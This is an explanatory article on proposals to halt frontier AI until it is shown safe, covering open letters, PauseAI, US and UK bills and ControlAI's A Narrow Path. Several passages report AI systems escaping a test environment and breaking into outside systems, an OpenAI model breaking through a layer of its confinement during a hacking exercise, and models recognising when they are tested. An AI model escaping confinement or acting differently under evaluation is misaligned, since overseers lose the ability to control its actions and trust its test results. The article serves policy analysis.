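# Proposals to halt frontier AI until it is shown to be safe

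## What it means to halt AI until it is shown to be safe

A conditional halt on artificial intelligence (AI) is a ban or pause on some part of AI development that ends when a stated condition is met. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers, legislators and treaty drafters have proposed several. Most target the few companies that build the most capable systems, and most would have developers stop, or continue only under licence, until someone shows that the next system is safe. The proposals differ over who must show this and what evidence would be enough.

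A food truck permit is a familiar example of conditional permission. The owner usually can't sell food without one, and to get it has to show a health inspector that the kitchen is clean and the refrigerator holds its temperature. If the inspector approves, an office issues the permit through a process with a form, a fee and some way to appeal. An owner who brings no evidence gets no permit, even if the kitchen is spotless. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, also compared AI to food trucks in September 2026, when he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill against superintelligent AI. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar said, "Cutting-edge AI technology is less regulated than the average food truck."

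The permit has five parts, and a conditional halt on AI needs the same five:

1. What stops. It may be work on one kind of system, all training above a certain size, or the release of a finished model.
2. What evidence ends the halt. The release condition is what must be true, or what someone must show, before the restriction lifts. The evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence has to be.
3. Who must supply the evidence. That party carries the burden of proof, and loses if the evidence is missing or unclear.
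4. Who judges it: a regulator, a panel of scientists, a treaty body, a parliament, or the company itself.
5. How the restriction ends: by a vote, a licence, an automatic expiry, or in stages.

A drafter can spell out the first part in detail and leave the others blank, and governments have done much the same. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to a model that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had released to the public three days earlier. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to stop AI systems already in use, records that the model returned in stages, on condition of evidence. The executive order in force at the time, issued a week earlier, did not settle who may order a deployment stopped. According to the same analysis, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a stopped system can return to use.

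### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation, while a narrow one only plays chess or ranks search results. OpenAI's Astra is a frontier model of autumn 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do, with no fixed threshold, and allows it to shift as the technology improves and as companies give systems more tools and permissions. This definition works for a survey of risks but badly for a law, since a developer needs to know before starting a project whether the law applies.

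Most drafters have settled on computation because they can measure it in advance. Developers train a model by running a program that shows it huge numbers of examples and keeps adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. One such process, from start to finish, is a training run. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), gives two examples from existing policy, neither of which imposed a halt. The European Union's AI Act places models above 10^25 FLOP in a category with extra duties, and President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked) required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

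A fast AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip at full speed would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* estimates that a developer would have to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra. Treaty drafters are drawn to numbers this large because a project that needs so much hardware is difficult to hide.

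Computation is still only an indirect measure of danger, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of the science (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A threshold that counts only the computation used in initial training would miss some of that progress.

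Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Most commonly, it means AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word in this sense, requiring a system to "significantly outperform all humans". Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of their bill, sets a lower bar. A system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that a British bill instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, covering any system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. Bans based on these three definitions may stop different sets of projects, since an AI could meet the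 British definition while being mediocre at some tasks, or meet the American one without threatening any government.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because a model's goals come from training rather than from rules developers write, and a model can learn a goal that fits every training example but is wrong in a new situation. An aligned system can still be unsafe, since a criminal can misuse a system that does what its user wants.

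### Four phrases that sound alike

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. The definition doesn't specify how unlikely harm must be or who has to be convinced. Campaigners tend to specify this with one of four phrases, often using them as if they meant the same thing.

A system is *proven safe* when a mathematical proof shows that the system, as modelled, cannot violate a written specification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one research agenda as a possible way out of a halt. Researchers would extract the algorithm hidden in a model's weights and attach a proof that the algorithm meets stated requirements.

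A system is *guaranteed safe* when some body vouches for its safety and is accountable for that guarantee. In *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (October 2026), the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ described a magazine column by Sanders as a call to halt the most powerful AI until a federal body guarantees that the technology is safe.

A system is *demonstrated safe* when its developer has presented enough evidence to satisfy a reviewer, though some doubt remains. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough in a stated setting.

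A system is *agreed to be safe* when enough of the right people accept that it is, whatever their reasons. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets this kind of condition, calling for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support.

Expert agreement, proof and an official guarantee are separate standards, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. Experts can agree that a system is safe when nobody has proved anything about it, a valid proof can concern a property that has little to do with the harm people fear, and an agency can guarantee safety on thin evidence. Some halts would end without any finding about safety. Under the bill that Sanders and Casar wrote, the pause on advanced AI lasts until a new regulator is running and has set rules and a review process. The regulator would not have to find any system safe before the pause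 ended; any such finding would presumably come later, model by model. This condition is much weaker than a guarantee of safety. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes protective legislation, so its end would depend on Congress acting rather than on a finding about safety.

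When the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" issue because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. The signatories had asked for consensus rather than proof, which is a different and arguably easier standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, replied that the drafters had probably meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Another participant argued that developers can prove safety before building. The blogger thezvi, who had signed the statement, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ball and thezvi disagree about the statement, but neither seems to want a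 literal requirement of proof.

### Why people propose a halt

Most of the proposals stem from a fear of extinction. Their supporters fear that people will build AI more capable than themselves, fail to align it, lose control of it, and die or lose their say over the future as a result. Some heads of AI companies share this fear. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies the technology, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within the next decade, in a post that appears in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day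 On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. These figures are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases, because there are none.

Experts disagree about how likely such an outcome is and how soon it could come, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI in 2025, dismissed the *Statement on Superintelligence* as a "Stop AI" letter and did not expect even human-level AI soon. Other opponents accept much of the danger but oppose a halt. Ball worries that enforcing one would take a global organisation with unchecked power. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely if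 they slow down. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, disagrees about slowing down in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He thinks developing superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome. His group drafted the British bill. More than 70 members of the Commons and the Lords asked the prime minister to support it, and the government refused, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

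The pace of AI development in 2025 and 2026 made the argument more urgent. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. Sanders's office presented all of this as AI escaping human control, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's case, the models seem to have reached the internet because the company and a testing partner misunderstood each other. Still, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies publicly asked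 for an international capacity to slow down automated AI research. In November Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. The claim had not been verified when Wang wrote.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. A conditional halt is one way to address this, since it pauses capability growth while evidence accumulates, but it depends on the evidence eventually arriving. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested, so a halt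 that depends on such tests could last a long time.

### The proposals by date

Unlike the other main proposals, the Red Lines call would forbid particular uses and behaviours and let other development continue.

- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute
- 2023: *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett
- 2023: a treaty for a global compute cap, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil
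- 2024: *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues
- 2024: the PauseAI Proposal, from the campaign group PauseAI
- 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues
- March 2025: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues
- September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines
- October 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence*
- November 2025: a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
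- 25 March 2026: the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in the US Senate
- 8 September 2026: the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, in the UK Parliament
- 23 September 2026: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress
- October 2026: the "hardwired pause", from an interdisciplinary group of researchers

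## What the open letters and PauseAI say must happen before work resumes

The most widely signed calls for a halt are also the shortest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from technology, wrote two of them, a letter of about a page in 2023 and a single sentence in 2025. PauseAI, a network of local protest groups, took its central idea from the first letter and developed it into an outline for a treaty. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the network in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

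All three texts clearly call for a halt, but they set different conditions for resuming work. The 2023 letter specifies a number of months, the 2025 statement requires agreement among scientists and the public, and PauseAI's proposal requires a guarantee of safety.

### Six months, and "safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. Labs could keep selling their existing models and continue other research. The letter didn't specify how to measure whether a system was more powerful. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute suggested pausing training runs whose total computation exceeded some threshold, but it didn't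 give a number.

The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outside experts would audit the protocols and oversee their use. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter's time limit was separate from its standard that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The labs were supposed to work on the protocols during the pause, but the institute never made finishing them a condition for restarting training. If the labs had finished in two months, the pause would still have had four months to run. If six months had passed without any protocols, the words "at least" would have allowed a longer pause, but nothing in the letter required one.

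Earlier in the letter, the institute came closer to setting a condition for resuming work. It wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that it will do good and that the risks are "manageable". They would need sound reasons for this confidence, and more of it for systems with larger potential effects. Taken literally, the condition would override the six months. It also requires more than safety, since the effects have to be good. The letter doesn't specify who has to be confident.

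The standard is also harder to apply than it sounds, because it doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, where it describes how sure a jury must be to convict. The institute's footnote cites as legal precedent a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That principle does limit the danger, but fairly loosely. Cars meet it, although nobody would claim beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone. A legislator could combine the two ideas by requiring inspectors to be sure, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the chance of a disaster is below some figure, but the letter doesn't give one.

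The pause could also have ended before there were competent auditors to check the protocols. The protocols needed rigorous auditing, but the institute listed "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" among the things that developers and policymakers still had to build, and it conceded in the FAQs that this wider work would take longer than six months.

The institute hoped that rival companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some of these experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed which ones to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. Some critics feared that other countries would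 catch up during the pause, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. This reply works only for a short pause, not for one that has to continue until the protocols are good enough.

The letter drew 31,810 signatures, though a few of the early ones were false because the text leaked before its launch and pranksters added other people's names. When the six months ended on 22 September 2023, no leading lab had announced a pause and no government had imposed the moratorium that the institute wanted as a fallback. The labs never paused, so nobody found out whether they could write protocols that met the standard. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, later founded his own AI company, xAI, as TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* recounts.

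Some people who worry about extinction from AI think the letter did harm. thezvi declined to sign it because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad at the time that it existed, which he now calls a mistake. He argues that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, assuming they all wanted that particular pause.

### Until scientists and the public agree

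The institute's second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree "that it will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong public buy-in. In March 2026, a coalition that the institute helped to organise repeated both conditions in a longer list of principles, described in The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

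"Not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could keep the prohibition in place after both were met, and a developer who had convinced every scientist would still have no right to build. The words "it will be done" refer to a future project, so scientists would have to agree about a plan, and presumably about the people carrying it out, before any superintelligence existed to examine. "Controllably" adds a requirement beyond safety. A system whose goals matched people's would arguably be safe even if nobody could switch it off or change those goals, but it wouldn't be controllable.

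The prohibition's scope is less clear. thezvi reads it as a ban on any action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He points out that if superintelligence is many years away, as the ban's loudest critics think, the ban would change almost nothing until then. Such a ban works only if someone can tell in advance which training run is dangerous. The 2023 letter at least defined its limit by comparison with an existing model.

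The statement also includes no means of enforcement and names no one to judge when the prohibition should end. It implicitly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build, because the prohibition stays in place if scientists never agree.

The signatories themselves seem to have different release conditions in mind. Their comments appear in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* superintelligence:

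- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the harm comes from misalignment or from malicious users.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". To him it is a proposal to require adequate safety measures.
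- Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, would keep the technology back until developers and their funders know that it can't escape human control.
- The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari see no need for superintelligence at all.

Bengio's standard is far harder to meet than Russell's. A developer might build a system that stays reliably under its operators' control but that a determined criminal could still use to plan an attack. Russell might well accept that system's safety measures, but Bengio's wording rules it out. Wolfsthal's version depends on what the developers themselves know, and many of the other signatories would hardly trust them to judge that.

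Published counts of the statement's signatures differ. thezvi counted 32,214 soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute gave the total as 134,015 in June 2026 and again in August, so it may not update the count often. It has also shown a lower number on the statement's own site, 71,390, which includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who objected to the "until proven safe" idea, also criticised the statement's vagueness, arguing that any version precise enough to enforce would not feel nice to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The writer Scott Alexander defended the vagueness as a first step, arguing that a short statement lets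 people discover that many others share their concern, and that they can draft specific plans afterwards. Kokotajlo, who signed, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

The statement doesn't name a body to decide when the prohibition should end. The best explanation is probably that naming one would have lost the institute some signatories. Without a named body, people who would trust a UN body, people who would trust only their own government and people who would trust neither could all sign the same sentence. As a result, nobody can tell from the statement when the prohibition should end.

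Another objection is that the conditions can never be met. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever satisfied both, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. This objection has some merit. Engineers broadly agree that airliners are safe, but they reached that view over decades of flights and crash investigations, whereas the statement requires agreement before superintelligence is developed. Its supporters could fairly reply that the conditions are meant to be very strict, because a first crash is tolerable for an airliner but a first failure might not be for a superintelligence.

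### How would anyone measure consensus and consent?

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* tries to correct misunderstandings about how it runs the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it. He said the questions didn't specify how AI would cause human extinction, what the imagined systems could do or when they would exist. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

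Van Erven's objection would apply even more strongly to a survey on the release condition. If researchers were asked whether superintelligence in general can be built safely, each would imagine a different system. To get a useful answer, the surveyors would have to show them a particular design. The company behind that design would have to disclose much of it, perhaps to researchers who work for its competitors.

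It also isn't clear which scientists to ask. The people who know most about frontier systems mostly work for the companies that build them, and they stand to gain if the ban ends. Excluding them would remove much of the expertise, but asking only them would let the industry decide whether its own work can resume. Nor is there an agreed threshold for "broad consensus", so it is unclear whether 70 per cent would be enough if the other 30 per cent expected a catastrophe.

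A standing panel could write an assessment instead of counting how many experts agree. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has warned that existing safeguards can't keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (November 2026). Such a panel could presumably also report when its members thought the safeguards had caught up, but governments would then argue over who sits on it.

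Public buy-in seems easier to measure, and the institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents were first told that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They were also told that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

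One question was how such AI should be developed. In the pollster's summary, the options included never, only "after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", through normal business processes, and as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 per cent chose never and 34 per cent chose to wait for confirmation. The institute added these to get its headline figure of 64 per cent. Another 16 per cent were "bought in" to development under current conditions, and the pollster classed a further 16 per cent as ambiguous.

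The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) refers in its highlights to AI that is "proven safe and controllable". A few paragraphs later, it describes the same 64 per cent as wanting "scientific agreement" first, as does Hardin's press release. The answer that respondents chose, at least in the pollster's summary, mentions confirmation rather than proof or scientific agreement, and does not specify who would confirm anything. The poll is good evidence that most Americans are wary of superhuman AI, but weak evidence that they want the statement's release condition in particular. Nearly half of the 64 per cent rejected any release condition by choosing "never".

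Tegmark went further in the press release, claiming that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The remaining 95 per cent include people who were unsure and the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes.

In answer to a second question in the same poll, 64 per cent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Respondents rated several approaches separately and could support as many as they liked. More people supported slow, heavily regulated development, at 73 per cent, and regulating AI "like software", which ranked third overall. If at least 64 per cent supported the pause and at least 64 per cent supported regulating AI like software, then at least 28 per cent must have supported both, even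 though most software goes on sale without anyone's permission. Many people probably hadn't thought about these options before and agreed with whatever sounded careful.

Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent either opposed superhuman AI outright or wanted confirmation first, against 49 per cent of low scorers. The institute takes this to mean that people who know more want tighter safeguards. However, the quiz included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects awareness of AI's dangers. By contrast, 52 per cent of people who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. That subgroup was small, so the figure has a wider margin of error, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on how one defines the informed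 public.

The poll gives some indication of what buy-in would take. If scientists confirmed that a superhuman system was controllable and safe, and everyone waiting for that confirmation came round, supporters would make up half of the population (34 plus 16 per cent). To get much further, a government would have to win over the undecided, since 30 per cent oppose the technology whatever the evidence. The second condition could therefore block development long after the first was met, unless "strong" buy-in means something less than a clear majority. The poll also covered only Americans, and the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, although the risks it lists would fall on everyone.

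The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland polls people more carefully, presenting arguments on each side before asking for their decision. In the summer of 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about five AI proposals under consideration in Congress. Majorities of Republicans and Democrats found the argument that regulation harms innovation at least somewhat persuasive, but still favoured all five. A referendum or a vote in parliament could also measure consent, with the advantage that voters would know their answer will have consequences.

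Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll were asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. They put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations at the top, and technology companies fourth.

### Until safety "can be guaranteed"

PauseAI's proposal is the most detailed of the three texts, and it specifies who would decide whether work can proceed. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all UN member states and an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before a training run above a certain size and again before deploying the finished model. PauseAI also called on individual governments, California's in particular, to pause without waiting for the treaty.

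The proposal has two thresholds for training. The agency's approval starts at a low level, for example 1 billion parameters, where parameters are essentially the weights that training adjusts. An ordinary laptop can run a model of that size. The strictest rule applies to general-purpose systems that meet any one of three tests:

1. more than 10^12 parameters, a thousand times the lower level;
2. more than 10^25 FLOP used in training, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act;
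3. capabilities that developers or regulators expect to exceed those of GPT-4.

Training such a system is permitted only if its safety "can be guaranteed". The text leaves out who would give the guarantee and what would support it. Since the agency approves training runs, the developer would presumably make the case and the agency would decide. The rule applies before there is a trained model to test, so the developer would have to argue from the design or from smaller models of the same kind. It is doubtful that anyone could guarantee much about a current AI system that way.

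Deployment has a different standard. The model exists by then, so independent experts can red-team it, deliberately attacking it to find out what it can be made to do, though PauseAI warns against relying entirely on such tests. The agency may allow deployment only if the model has no dangerous capabilities. Read literally, this rule seems to bar the use of every superintelligence, even a safe one, because a system that outperforms all humans at cognitive tasks would also be better than them at hacking, whether or not it ever chose to hack anything. PauseAI may have meant dangerous behaviour, which would be a less strict standard but much harder to check.

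PauseAI also requires more than safety. Even if people learn to build controllable AI, the group wants it built and deployed only under strong democratic control, because a superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to hold. This resembles the statement's requirement of public buy-in, but buy-in could be a one-off decision, while democratic control has to continue after the system is running.

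In a later revision, PauseAI (2025) began calling the pause "temporary" and replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a threshold of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that much, so the threshold stayed roughly where it was and became easier to check. It will cover smaller and smaller models as training methods improve, because a system only has to meet one of the three tests. AI summits had produced nothing legally binding, so PauseAI also asked for a new and faster way of making treaties in which no single country has a veto.

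The April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal (PauseAI, 2026) would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to the instructions the AI would receive or the values its makers had instilled. This veto provides a procedure for "democratic control", though how hard it would be to use depends on how large the coalition must be. Whatever the required size, the pause would be easy to start and difficult to end, because no single country could stop the treaty, while a coalition could prevent deployment.

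Unlike the institute's two texts, the proposal also covers enforcement. Inspectors would track AI chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. It expects enforcement to get harder, though, because better hardware and algorithms might eventually let someone train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. The group therefore suggests limiting the publication of new training methods and holding back the performance of chips. These measures could in time extend the pause from a handful of companies to academic journals and the whole computer industry. PauseAI acknowledges that a badly executed pause can backfire.

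PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sums up the demand more simply, as a global halt to frontier AI development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Under the proposal, each large training run needs its own approval and its own guarantee indefinitely, so the pause would gradually become a permanent licensing system. The summary suggests instead that the halt would end once researchers know how to build safe AI. "Know how" is also a weaker standard than "guaranteed", since surgeons know how to do a heart bypass safely but would not guarantee the result.

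Some protesters state the condition even more briefly. At a march that PauseAI's UK branch organised in London in November 2026, a protester named Chris called for an immediate moratorium on training the larger systems until people can do it safely. The same month, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices under the name Stop The AI Race. They wanted a treaty between the United States and China to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, and some of their chants were just about hitting the brakes.

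Another group, Stop AI, seeks a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, with no conditions for lifting it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024, and it grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag. They had fallen out with PauseAI because its leaders wouldn't allow illegal protests.

The two groups' demands are more similar than their names suggest. When Transformer's guide first appeared, a PauseAI supporter wrote in to say that the group was "anti-AGI", not anti-AI. The 2024 and 2025 versions of PauseAI's proposal also allow for the possibility that nobody ever solves alignment, and perhaps that nobody can. In that case, PauseAI wrote, "we should never allow training of such systems". The proposal has no test for telling an unsolvable problem from an unsolved one, but this matters little because the temporary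 pause would last until safety is guaranteed in either case.

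## A Narrow Path: licences, and the rule that AI systems be bounded

PauseAI says little about what developers would have to submit before a large training run. Andrea Miotti's British campaign group, ControlAI, gives more detail in *A Narrow Path*, the plan he published with Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten in October 2024. The group also wrote short briefs that turn part of the plan into proposals for national laws. Developers would need a licence for large projects, and companies couldn't get one for projects above a ceiling of roughly human-level ability across general tasks.

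### Twenty years without superintelligence

The plan has three phases, which its authors number from zero:

- Phase 0, Safety: countries pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability: international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of rogue projects.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: researchers build the science needed for "transformative AI under human control", meaning AI that could automate much human work but remains a tool.

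Miotti explained the 20-year figure in a 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it a forcing function. If drafters have a number to meet, they can ask whether all the measures together would stop superintelligence for that long, not just whether each one helps a little. He also thinks governments and scientists need about that much time to build new institutions and a field of research. Miotti and his co-authors expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, so their measures had to last longer than their slowest forecast.

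The 20 years are a minimum. Miotti agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the ban should last as long as it takes to understand and align these systems, and that the number mainly gives people something to rally around.

In Phase 1, countries would set up an agency like the one PauseAI wants, to track computing power and check that each member enforces the rules. They would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. Inspectors could then calculate how long a country that broke the agreement would need to train a forbidden model, much as nuclear inspectors estimate how long a country would need to make a bomb. A joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do, and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe.

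### The four prohibitions

ControlAI would ban four things regardless of a model's size:

1. AIs improving AIs. AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.
2. Escape. A system must not leave its designated environment or reach outside networks.
3. Unbounded AIs. Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case for it.
4. Superhuman general intelligence. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

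The bans on self-improvement and escape protect all the other rules. If a system can improve itself, a limit on its abilities won't hold for long, and if it can leave its environment, restrictions inside that environment don't matter. Miotti compared this to a prisoner who can open his own cell. He cited a 2024 OpenAI test in which a model called o1 was given a hacking exercise that turned out to be broken. The model gained access to the machinery running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It never left OpenAI's servers, but it got through one layer of its confinement.

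Under the ban on escape, a regulator could object even to access that the developer has authorised, if it considers that access too broad to be safe. Most AI agents would need the regulator to tolerate their access to other systems, since that access is largely what makes them useful.

The wording of this ban varies between versions of ControlAI's brief, and the difference affects the burden of proof. In the general version, systems "must not be able to escape", while in the British and American versions they "must not escape". A developer complies with the shorter wording as long as its system doesn't escape, but a system that could escape violates the longer wording even if it never does. Miotti prefers the stricter rule. He would require the company to show that its system can't escape, and to remove or constrain the ability if it finds that the system can. A company that could do neither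 would have to give up the system.

The ceiling on general intelligence has a different problem, because nobody can measure general intelligence. Miotti himself has complained that science has no way to compare an AI's intelligence with a cat's or a person's. ControlAI therefore uses the amount of computation as a substitute. A Narrow Path leaves the development of a better measure to Phase 2, although the ban that depends on it begins in Phase 0.

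### What "bounded" means

Miotti based the rule on ordinary engineering. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone builds it. AI developers can't do the same, because they find out what a model can do only after training it, and users may still be discovering new abilities a year later. He wants developers to state before deployment what a system will and won't be able to do, and to give good reasons for believing it.

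ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the general version of the brief, turns this into a requirement for a safety case. A system is unbounded if nobody has a robust argument that it "won't use the capabilities of concern".

To make that argument, a developer would need a list of the capabilities. A new AI Safety Board would presumably write it, since ControlAI would have the board define capabilities for licensing. Miotti would include anything that a country considers dangerous or has made illegal, such as help with biological weapons or with classified information about nuclear ones. The developer would then have to convince the regulator on each item. But ControlAI doesn't define "robust" or explain how a developer could appeal a rejection.

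It is also unclear whether the developer must show that a system can't do something or only that it won't. A locksmith can open his neighbour's door, but the neighbour may have good reasons to trust that he won't. The words "won't use" would allow a developer to argue the same about an AI. Miotti's examples in the interview are mostly about inability, which is usually easier to check. To argue that a capable system will choose not to use its abilities, the developer would need to know its goals, which would first require progress on alignment.

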